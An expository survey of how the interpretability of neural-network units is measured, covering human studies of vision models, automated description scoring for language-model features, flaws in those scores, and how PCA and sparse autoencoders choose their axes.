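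In the second task, participants wrote a short description of what the unit represented and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers call success at describing units *semanticity* and measure it in two ways. *Plausibility* is how well a description matches crops from the unit's nine top photographs, centred on the most active position, as scored by a version of CLIP. Descriptions paired with the wrong unit's images score 0.19 on average. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same unit are, as scored by a language model that compares sentences.

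Neither measure checks the description against new images, so if every crop shows a bird's foot on a branch, people may all describe the foot when the unit responds to the branch. The clicking task is closer to the forced-choice test because it requires people to make a prediction.

### Six models compared

About 440 people took part online. Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives each model's median scores and average confidence, with localizability scored from 0 to 100.

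| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

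ViT-B is the fairest comparison for the foundation models because it is about the same size. All four foundation models scored below it on localizability, plausibility and agreement. This fits the 2023 result that newer networks were no easier to interpret, and is a stronger finding because these models did worse.

The heatmaps are estimates of where a unit is active, so Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from a different method. ViT-B stayed first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed in the bottom two places, but the gaps at the top narrowed. ViT-B scored 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, while ViT-S fell to 69.2. The low scores of SigLIP and DINOv2 therefore seem robust, whereas ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP in this task depends more on the method. ViT-B's lead in plausibility was more consistent, as it beat all four foundation models with each of six other scoring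 models.

The autoencoders could also cause differences, because a second one trained from a different random start learns partly different units. Between 50% and 84% of a model's units had a close match in the second autoencoder. Restricting the comparison to those units changed localizability by at most about three points, and both supervised models still scored higher than the other four.

People's confidence did not match any of these results. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. If people had only been asked whether the units seemed understandable, as in the "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" ratings, DINOv2 might well have come out as the most interpretable of the six. Other researchers have treated its units as a reference for interpretable units.

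### What goes along with interpretability

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that might explain the differences. The strongest candidate was *locality*, which measures how concentrated a unit's activity is in a small part of the image. It is 0 when the heatmap is uniform and 1 when all the activity falls on a single pixel. Across the six models, locality had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. Viewers can name what is under a small spot on a dog's ear, but when activity is spread over half the scene they have to guess what the active regions share.

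DINOv3 fits this explanation. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. But the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that locality is the reason.

The other candidate was agreement with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass. On one collection of such judgements, models that agreed more with people were also more interpretable (correlations of 0.84 to 0.85 on the three measures). On a second collection, the correlations were weaker (0.6 to 0.71) and not significant. Interpretability was not significantly related to agreement about fine distinctions, such as those between species of butterfly, or to attending to the same parts of an image as people do.

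The paper's title refers to its finding that performance on three standard tasks did not significantly predict interpretability. With only six models, this is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48 with localizability and −0.60 with plausibility, and accuracy at dividing images into labelled regions had a correlation of −0.77 with plausibility. Either a real, moderate trade-off or chance could produce these correlations. Having so few models also makes it hard to separate locality from agreement about broad similarities, since a model may have both for a common reason.

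In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues had expected that, within each network, units with a sharp local peak of activity would be easier for people than units with diffuse activity. They found no reliable relationship, and how rarely a unit was active did little to predict ease either. They examined neurons and channels, while Colin and colleagues examined autoencoder units and averaged the results over each model. Locality may help explain why one model's units are easier to interpret than another's, but not which neurons in a given network will be easy.

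## Written descriptions and automated scores

Experiments with people cost too much to cover whole networks. Klindt and colleagues put the cost of the 2023 study of nine image networks at $12,000, or about $16 for each of its 756 units. At that rate, testing the 34 million units in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder would cost more than half a billion dollars.

Researchers have automated the work in two ways. In one, a language model writes a description of each unit, and a program scores how well the description predicts the unit's activations. In the other, which uses no descriptions, researchers measure how similar a unit's top inputs are or give a model a test like the ones people took.

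### Simulating a unit from its description

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first approach in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. It has four steps:

1. A program collects passages that strongly activate the unit and writes each token's activation next to it, as a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. A language model, the *explainer*, reads these passages and writes a short description of what activates the unit.
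3. The same model or another one, the *simulator*, reads the description and some further passages without activations, and predicts the activation on every token.
4. The program computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the *simulation score*.

If *a* is the real activation on a token, *p* the prediction, and *ā* and *p̄* their averages, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²],

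where the sums run over all tokens in all the test passages. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated predictions give about 0.

Suppose an explainer has described a unit as responding to "dogs and their toys", and the test is a single sentence of five tokens.

| Token | Real activation | Prediction | Product of the deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | (−2) × (−3) = 6 |
| dog | 8 | 10 | 6 × 7 = 42 |
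| chased | 2 | 0 | 0 × (−3) = 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | (−2) × (−3) = 6 |
| ball | 0 | 5 | (−2) × 2 = −4 |

The averages are 2 and 3, and the products of the deviations add up to 50. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the predictions, so *r* = 50/√(48 × 80) = 0.81. The description loses some credit because toys don't activate the unit. The simulator has to predict the pattern of activations but not their scale, so doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged.

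### Top passages only, or random ones too

A score based only on top-ranked passages cannot show whether the description also fits passages that leave the unit inactive. OpenAI's benchmark therefore mixes top passages with random ones, which can reveal when a description is too broad.

The mixture also makes part of the task easier. If we add a second sentence to the example, "We paid the bill", with a full stop as its fifth token, and set its activations and predictions to zero throughout, the score over all ten tokens rises from 0.81 to 0.84. A simulator that predicts 1 for every token of the dog sentence and 0 for every token of the other scores 0.42 over both sentences, even though it does not identify which word matters. On the dog sentence alone, its predictions do not vary, so the correlation is undefined and it gets no credit.

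Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured this effect on 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. Giving every token its passage's true average activation, with no information about individual tokens, scored 0.288. Because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first, predicting 1 on those five and 0 on the rest scored 0.227 without using the description or the text.

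GPT-4 had not seen that order, so it cannot have used this shortcut. Its predictions also had a modest correlation of 0.143 with the real activations *within* passages. The problem is that a score of 0.2 might reflect either a good description of a few words or a vague idea of the topic. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part of the score separately, next to the best score that a rule can get without using the description.

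Random passages are also a weak test of whether a description is too broad. In a 2024 report on automated descriptions, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this unit, but a simulator that predicts a high activation on every "stop" will still score well because few random passages contain the word.

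### Cheaper questions

Simulation is expensive because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. EleutherAI replaced it with two yes-or-no tasks. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to predict which of several passages activate the unit. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the unit. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million units with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about $2,500 by either method, compared with $96,000 for simulation. The average of the two new scores correlated with the simulation score at 0.61.

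Other pipelines have a language model write new text from the description, then score the description by whether that text activates the unit. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of descriptions failed this test, either because they left out necessary context or because the language model wrote poor examples. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists another family of scores, which measure how the unit affects the network's output.

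A unit's effect on the model's output can help explain it when the inputs that activate it do not. One unit in a small language model was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common, and the explainer could not find a pattern. But the unit made the model more likely to produce "she", "her" and "herself" next, and the explainer wrote a sensible description once it was given that list. Any score based on the inputs would have made this unit look meaningless.

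Fuzzing also has a shortcut that doesn't use the description. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 units of GPT-2 small. The activating examples are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the unit activates most strongly on the middle token, because the pipeline cuts each passage around the token with the strongest activation. Correctly marked examples therefore almost always have the middle token marked, while incorrectly marked ones almost never do. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave an accuracy of 97.9%, averaged over the two kinds of example. The language models, which had read the descriptions, reached 83.8%.

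Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. A rule that only counts marks depends less on the reconstruction, and it reached 96.9%. These results do not show that the language models used either shortcut. Only 16 examples per model had a middle mark that pointed to the wrong answer, and the models rarely gave that answer.

Chen also checked whether cropping distorts simulation scores, using a commercial model called Jev as the simulator for 49 units. The average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's cropped examples and 0.331 on longer passages cut at random positions. The units ranked similarly in both (a rank correlation of 0.73). When Chen swapped the descriptions between units, the score on the longer passages fell to 0.013, so the descriptions evidently contained real information about the units. Comparisons between units may hold despite the cropping,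 but an absolute score means little unless one knows how the test examples were cut.

### Similarity among the top images

Klindt and colleagues' *interpretability index* is the average similarity between pairs of a unit's top five images, so it needs no written description of the unit. They tried three measures of similarity: average colour, class label, and LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a separate image network.

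To validate LPIPS, Klindt and colleagues reran trials from the 2023 study with a program in place of the participants. The program chose the query most similar to any of the nine top images. In the early layers of one network, its agreement with people's choices reached an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in the later layers, perhaps because people judging those layers relied more on what the objects were. The researchers therefore confined most of their analysis to an early layer of ResNet-50.

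They used the index to test whether some directions are more interpretable than neurons. They grouped images with similar activations using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and took each group's centre as a direction. The top images for these directions were more alike than those for single neurons, principal components or the sparse autoencoder they tried. They also added pairs of neurons together. Most pairs gave less coherent top images than the better neuron alone, but a good fraction gave more coherent ones, as expected under superposition if a feature is spread over several neurons.

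K-means has an advantage in this comparison because it groups images that the network represents alike, and such images often look alike too. Similar top images are also weak evidence by themselves, as the random directions in BERT showed. Klindt and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the simulated trials with less extreme images. The K-means directions remained easier to predict than neurons at every level of difficulty, and the same was true of recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.

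Zimmermann and colleagues published their own automated version of the forced-choice test in 2024.

### Finding the intruder

For text, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* uses an *intruder test*. The evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate the unit, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the unit's activations when ranked by strength, so the test can evaluate weak activations separately from strong ones.

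Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who wrote the paper, took the test themselves on 56 autoencoder units from the small language model SmolLM2. Their average accuracy was 65%, and 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the units and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same units had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, although the model usually did somewhat worse. Paulo and Belrose take this as reassurance that language models are not finding convoluted patterns that people would miss.

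The intruder test was designed to separate a unit's interpretability from the quality of its description. A low simulation score can mean that the explainer described a clear unit badly. A low intruder score can't result from a bad description, so it is better evidence against the unit itself, or at least against the evaluator's ability to see the pattern. A high score is less conclusive, because the intruder is an unrelated passage and a vague impression of the topic may be enough to identify it. The test also highlights active tokens in the four activating passages but random tokens in the intruder, and the random highlights might look out of place. The only human evaluators were the two researchers who had designed the test.

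A variant of this test measures how a unit's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. All five passages activate the unit, but one comes from a different part of its activation range. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If most units had a single meaning and were simply on or off, accuracy should have been close to chance, or 20%. With four weak passages and one strong one, accuracy was no better than chance and sometimes only about 13%, so the units do not behave like simple scales either.

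Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs even less compute, in which a small model converts passages into lists of numbers and the test checks whether activating passages lie close together. It did barely better than chance except on the strongest activations, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores. They attribute this to the small model not focusing on the active tokens. Most of the units that scored poorly were probably clearer than their scores suggest.

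### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated scores were lower for a network that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion connection strengths. For each size, they compared the trained model with several random versions. One was the model before training. In another, they replaced every connection strength with a random number, keeping the average and spread of the trained values.

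They trained sparse autoencoders on many layers of each version, drew 100 units from each autoencoder, and used Llama 3.1 70B to write descriptions of the units and score them by fuzzing. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

The control's scores were close to chance. But for the largest model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained version. Standard measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations also did not clearly distinguish the random versions from the trained one.

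This is probably because many units in the random models respond to a single word. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can pick these out. One such unit responded to "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Its description was poor (it mentioned people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations), but many one-word units are easy to describe.

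The score is accurate in such a case, because the unit does respond to the word and a description that names the word can predict its activations. But a high average score is not evidence that the network has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread increased with depth in the trained model but not in the random ones. Some units in the trained model responded to many different words and had accurate descriptions. The average fuzzing score does not show this difference.

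Other experiments have found a clearer gap between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues' scores distinguished a trained one-layer language model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models. Autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from untrained ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way word meanings are. In image networks, Klindt and colleagues found that the top images for K-means directions were more similar to one another than those for neurons, even when the networks were untrained.

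Comparing every score with the score for a random network is a simple remedy, but it doesn't show whether a unit is useful to the trained network. A unit that responds to a single word can be useful even if a random network would have one too.

### Measures that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation scoring to images and asked whether other common measures agree with it. Their program divides each image into a grid of 16 squares, and a captioning model describes each square. A language model then reads the captions and activations for five top images and writes a description of the unit. It also predicts the activations on the squares of five other top images and five random ones.

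To check these scores, they asked people to do the same task for two units, one for branches and one for water, and got usable answers from 16 people. The language model's average scores were 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, compared with 0.51 and 0.63 for people. Across 14 test images, the model's scores and people's scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is encouraging but weak support, because both units were easy to name and the interval ranges from almost no relationship to a very strong one. In a better control, shuffling the captions reduced one autoencoder's average simulation score from 0.35 to −0.01.

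In their main comparison, Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three designs, three image models and three photograph collections. They computed six standard measures for each autoencoder, including how accurately it rebuilt the activations, what share of its units were active at once, and how far its directions overlapped. None correlated strongly with the simulation score, using a threshold of 0.6. The *monosemanticity score*, meant to measure whether a unit's most activating images are alike, also did not correlate strongly with the simulation score or any other measure. They conclude that no single measure can establish interpretability.

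The disagreement partly reflects how the paper defines the monosemanticity score, which gives units low scores mostly for being rarely active. For every pair of images, the formula multiplies their similarity by the unit's activation on each, then averages over all pairs in the collection. A unit that is fully active on ten identical photographs out of 1,000 and inactive on the rest is highly selective, but it scores only 0.00009 out of a possible 1 because only 90 of the 999,000 ordered pairs add anything to the average.

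Many of the autoencoders were also not very sparse. In one design, about half of the 12,288 units were active at once. In another, a fifth were, so about 2,500 units described at most 768 activations. The third design had about 100 active at a time, and its simulation scores averaged 0.35, compared with 0.26 and 0.08 for the other two. The denser designs may therefore have scored low because their units really were harder to interpret.

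A low score for an individual unit, though, could have several causes. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that captions omit visual detail, that the grid can cut an object in half, and that captioning errors carry through to the final score. They suggest that newer models could process the images directly.

### Descriptions that fit only the top

When researchers ask people to rate a description of a neuron, they usually show the images that activate the neuron most and ask how well the description fits. "Animal" would pass this test for a neuron that responds only to lizards. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead used the whole dataset, measuring the correlation between the neuron's activation on each image and whether the image contains the thing described. Images of cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive would then lower the score for "animal".

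Asking people about every image would be too expensive, and a random sample might contain no lizards. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images fit the description. They showed people more of the images for which both this estimate and the neuron's activation were informative, and weighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling.

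Rater errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated that an individual rater was wrong about 13% of the time. If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, such a rater would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 images without one. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine several raters' answers, with a prior based either on the assumption that most concepts are rare or on SigLIP's guess.

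Oikarinen and colleagues compared five ways of describing neurons, on 100 random neurons from each of two image networks. Linear Explanations did best, with or without SigLIP's guesses to help interpret the human answers. Its average correlation was only about 0.2 with those guesses and between 0.11 and 0.12 without them. Two methods that use large language models did not outperform simpler ones. The researchers attribute this to the two methods' focus on the most activating images, which leads to overly specific descriptions, and to the uneven quality of the descriptions.

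EleutherAI had found a similar problem with text. Descriptions based only on a unit's top passages were too narrow and scored worse than those based on passages from the whole range of activations. This part of the failure comes from the descriptions, and showing the explainer more varied examples reduces it.

Much of the rest may be due to the neurons themselves, since "cat" can never fully describe a neuron that responds to cats and cars, whoever writes the description. In an automated version of the evaluation, most methods did better when they could combine several concepts, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore call for better descriptions, more interpretable models, or both. They also expect the methods based on language models to do better on autoencoder units, because a few top images should reveal more about a unit with only one meaning.

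## How principal components and autoencoders choose their axes

Neurons are part of the network, but researchers have to calculate principal components and autoencoder units from a layer's activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders optimize for different things, so the inputs that activate their axes most can be quite different.

### Directions of greatest variance

Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, sets out the standard derivation of PCA. It starts by centring the activations, which means subtracting each neuron's average over the dataset. Let *x* be the list of centred activations for one input. The input's score on a direction *w* of length 1 is *w*·*x*. Because the scores average zero, their variance is the average of (*w*·*x*)², which equals

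*w*ᵀ*Cw*.

*C* is the covariance matrix, a table with one row and one column per neuron. The entry for neurons 3 and 8, for instance, is the average product of their centred activations, and it is positive if the two tend to be high on the same inputs.

The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. Its length has to stay fixed at 1, because otherwise a longer *w* would always give a larger variance. With that restriction, calculus shows that the variance can only reach its maximum where

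*Cw* = *vw*

for some number *v*. A direction with this property is an *eigenvector* of *C*, and *v* is its *eigenvalue*, which equals the variance of the scores along *w*. PCA therefore calculates the eigenvectors and sorts them by eigenvalue. The second component has the largest variance among directions perpendicular to the first, the third has the largest among those perpendicular to both, and so on.

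Principal components have two poles because centred scores average zero, so if any input scores above zero, another must score below it. But the two poles may not be equally informative. If 1% of inputs have a feature that adds 10 to their score, then after centring those inputs score 9.9 and all the others score −0.1. The bottom inputs then show only that the feature is absent. Which pole counts as the top is arbitrary.

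Under superposition, a layer has more features than neurons. There are no more principal components than neurons, so some components must mix several features. Components can also mix features when there are fewer features, because the components have to be perpendicular and the features' directions may not be.

Principal components can also be unstable. If two of them have the same variance, so does every direction in the plane they span, and the choice of perpendicular axes in that plane is arbitrary. If the variances are close but not equal, a new sample of inputs can rotate the axes substantially and change the top and bottom inputs, even though the network is the same.

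### Autoencoders with a bottleneck

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its *encoder* turns the input *x* into a list of numbers *z*, and its *decoder* turns *z* into a reconstruction *x̂*. Training reduces the squared error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the sum of the squared differences between the input's numbers and the reconstruction's. If *z* has fewer numbers than *x*, the autoencoder has a *bottleneck* and cannot simply copy its input.

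In a linear autoencoder, the encoder and decoder are matrix multiplications, *z* = *W*₁*x* and *x̂* = *W*₂*z*. With *k* units in the bottleneck and centred inputs, the best possible reconstruction is the one that PCA gives with its first *k* components. The two methods find the same *subspace*, the set of all combinations of those *k* components, but may use different axes within it.

Suppose an input scores 3 and 1 on the first two principal components. Two units in a linear autoencoder could have those values, or they could have the sum and the difference, 4 and 2. The decoder would then recover 3 as half of 4 + 2, and 1 as half of 4 − 2. Both pairs give the same reconstruction, so minimizing the error does not favor either pair. More generally, as Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) explain in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, replacing the encoder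 weights *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and the decoder weights *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves the error unchanged for any invertible matrix *A*.

Two autoencoders that rebuild the activations equally well can have units with quite different top inputs. Plaut trained an autoencoder with 16 units on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The units' directions looked nothing like the first 16 principal components. Plaut then decomposed the decoder's weights and approximately recovered the components, though seven had the opposite sign.

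Bao and colleagues proved that penalising each unit's weights by a different amount singles out the principal components, with the least penalised unit taking the direction with the most variance. Training found the right subspace quickly but took much longer to rotate the axes into line with the components, because rotating them hardly changes the error.

With only one unit, a linear autoencoder has no such freedom and learns the first principal component. It can still miss structure that does not affect the variance. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) constructs data with a hidden direction of this kind. A nonlinear autoencoder can find it, but PCA and a linear autoencoder do not.

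### Many units, few of them active

A sparse autoencoder replaces the bottleneck with a limit on how many units are active at once. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the design is used because a large collection of texts covers many concepts, but any one sentence contains very few.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as

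*z* = ReLU(*W*enc(*x* − *b*pre) + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec*z* + *b*pre.

Here *x* is the layer's activations on one input. The function ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each row of *W*enc determines when one unit becomes active, and the matching column of *W*dec is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The vector *b*pre acts as a learned centre, and *b*enc shifts the level at which each unit switches on. Training minimises

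‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁,

where the *L1 penalty* ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the units' activations, and *λ* sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

Gradient-based training cannot directly penalise the number of active units, because a slight change to an activation usually leaves that number the same. Barez and colleagues describe a way to lower the L1 penalty without switching off any units. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at 1.

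The penalty also makes activations too small. If a single unit with activation *z* reconstructs a point at distance 2 along its direction, the loss is (2 − *z*)² + *λz*, which is smallest at *z* = 2 − *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.2, the activation is 1.9 instead of 2.

Gao and colleagues avoid this with *TopK*, which needs no penalty. It keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero:

*z* = TopK(*W*enc(*x* − *b*pre)).

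TopK removes many weak activations, which tend to be the hardest to interpret. But it also makes a zero more ambiguous, because a unit's activation depends on the other units. A unit that would have had an activation of 3 is set to zero if *k* others have larger values, even though the feature it detects may be present.

Both versions produce units quite unlike principal components. The units' activations are never negative, so a feature and its opposite need separate units. The units are also numerous. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4, and compared training methods on smaller autoencoders in which 128 of 32,768 units (0.4%) were active at a time.

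When Gao and colleagues took no precautions, up to 90% of an autoencoder's units were *dead*, which they defined as inactive on 10 million tokens. They then started the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead units to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. With both changes, only 7% of the units in their 16-million-unit autoencoder were dead.

Other units are active on a large share of inputs, even though the method is meant to produce sparse ones. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that such units tend to form pairs with opposite directions. Each pair reconstructs the positive and negative sides of a single axis, so someone who displays only one unit sees only half of that axis. Some frequent units tracked a token's position in the text, while others reconstructed a principal component. When Sun and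 Stolfo removed the frequent units' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, far fewer frequent units appeared, which suggests that they come from the model's activations rather than a fault in training.

Running PCA twice on the same activations gives the same axes, except that their signs may flip and axes with equal variance may differ. Sparse autoencoders are less repeatable, as the comparison of six vision models showed. According to Barez and colleagues, two training runs often share fewer than half of their units, although units that activate often and have clear meanings tend to recur.

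### Three features in a plane

A small example shows how the two methods can divide up the same activations. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features: dogs, boats and clocks. Every picture shows exactly one of them, and all three are equally common. A dog produces the activations (2, 0), a boat (−1/2, √3/2) and a clock (−1/2, −√3/2). The directions from the origin to these three points are 120° apart.

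The average of the three points is (1/3, 0). After centring, the variance is 25/18, or about 1.39, along the horizontal axis and 0.5 along the vertical axis. The covariance between the two is zero, so the principal components are the horizontal and vertical axes, which account for 74% and 26% of the variance.

We can compare this with three rectified units, each with a direction *d* that points at one of the three features. Each unit's activation is ReLU(*d*·*x*), where *x* is the uncentred point.

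| Picture | First component | Second component | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.67 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.83 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | −0.83 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first component has dogs at the top and a mixture of boats and clocks at the bottom. Boats and clocks are together only because both lie on the opposite side of the average from dogs. A viewer might label the component "animals versus manufactured objects", but that label has no basis in how the layer works. The second component has boats at one end and clocks at the other, and dogs score zero. Each rectified unit, by contrast, responds to only one of the three kinds of picture.

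PCA keeps all the information here. A plot of both scores would show three separate points, but reading the axes one at a time produces a misleading label.

The L1 penalty is lower for the three units. When decoder directions have length 1, the activations needed to rebuild a point must add up to at least the point's distance from the origin. They equal that distance only if every active unit points straight at the point. With the three units, the activations add up to 2, 1 and 1 for the different points, an average of 1.33 per picture. Four one-sided units pointing right, left, up and down, along the principal components, could also rebuild every point, but their activations would add up to 2, 1.37 and 1.37, an average of 1.58.

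The example also shows how unstable principal components can be. If dogs moved to (1, 0), the variance would be 0.5 in every direction, and PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes. The first component is horizontal and separates dogs from the rest if dogs are at (1.1, 0), but it is vertical and separates boats from clocks if dogs are at (0.9, 0). The three units' directions would be the same in all these cases.

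The units do so well partly because each picture shows only one feature. If a picture showed both a dog and a boat, and their effects added up, it would lie at (1.5, √3/2). The dog unit's activation would be 1.5 and the boat unit's would be zero, so the boat would go undetected. A trained encoder could partly correct for this, because its weights need not match the decoder's directions. But three overlapping features in two dimensions will still interfere, as in the toy models of superposition that Elhage and colleagues studied.

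### Faces and cats

In the plane, the units' directions were chosen to match known features. When Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) wrote *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, it was an open question whether training on real images would find anything comparable. They trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder on 10 million unlabeled images, each from a different YouTube video. Unlike the autoencoders above, which learned from another network's activations, this one learned from the images themselves.

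"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" looked for a unit that responded to faces, using 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit, the paper tried 20 cut-offs and kept the one that best separated faces from other images. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". The paper also showed the 48 test images that activated this unit most and an image optimised to activate it, and concluded from both that the unit responded to faces. The best units for cats' faces and human bodies were right about 75% and 77% of the time, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no".

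Picking the best of many units and cut-offs on the same test images inflates these figures. An untrained copy of the network gives a rough estimate of the inflation. Its best unit, picked in the same way, reached only 67.0% on faces, so most of the improvement came from training. When Le and colleagues removed the training images in which a program had detected a face, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below the 74.0% of the best simple filter.

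The accuracy figures are better evidence than the top images. More than a third of the test images showed faces, so even 48 images picked at random would have included about 17 with faces. At 81.7% accuracy, the unit misclassified almost one test image in five, which can't be inferred from its top images.

### When a feature is a continuous quantity

Some properties, such as temperature, vary smoothly instead of falling into separate categories like dogs, boats and clocks. If a layer represents temperature along a straight line and little else varies, the first principal component ranks every input from cold to hot. A sparse autoencoder might divide the same line between two opposite units, one for cold and one for hot.

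The division can go much further if the line is curved. Suppose a layer represents hue as a point on a circle, going from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Two principal components reconstruct the circle exactly, and a plot of their scores shows it. PCA determines the plane of the circle, but the choice of axes within that plane is arbitrary because the variance is the same in every direction.

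A sparse autoencoder could also rebuild the circle with four one-sided units pointing right, left, up and down. But the L1 penalty is lower with more units, because each colour then lies closer to the direction of some unit. If the circle has radius 1 and the reconstruction is exact, the activations must add up to at least 1 for every point. The average total is 1.27 with four evenly spaced units, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. Each extra unit therefore lowers the penalty a little, although the circle doesn't consist of eight or 24 separate features.

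In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 units to reconstruct points from a circle, and the units divided the circle into arcs. Adding units kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. If the points represented hues, a display of the inputs that activate each unit most and least would make the unit look like a detector for one narrow band of hues, and no unit's display would show that the hues form a circle.

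Units that divide up a common feature may also be unavailable for rarer ones. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, dividing a feature among extra units helped only for the most frequent feature, and an autoencoder with 100 million units represented just 3 million distinct features. But when the points' distance from the centre varied as well as their angle, the autoencoders did not divide up the shape, and adding units soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case is closer to real networks.

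Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They wrote sentences from templates in which only one thing changed, such as the day of the week, the year, a temperature or a colour. PCA on the activations gave smooth shapes in which similar values lay close together, such as a loop for the days of the week. Positions between the days also affected the model's predictions, which changed gradually as the researchers moved its activations from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday.

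A few principal components described each shape well, but five types of sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer spread it over many more units than it had dimensions. Different units responded to different days. Of the units that responded to years, many responded to the last digit, so their activation peaked every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who saw the top inputs of a last-digit unit might correctly label it "years ending in 7" without realising that the model also places years in order.

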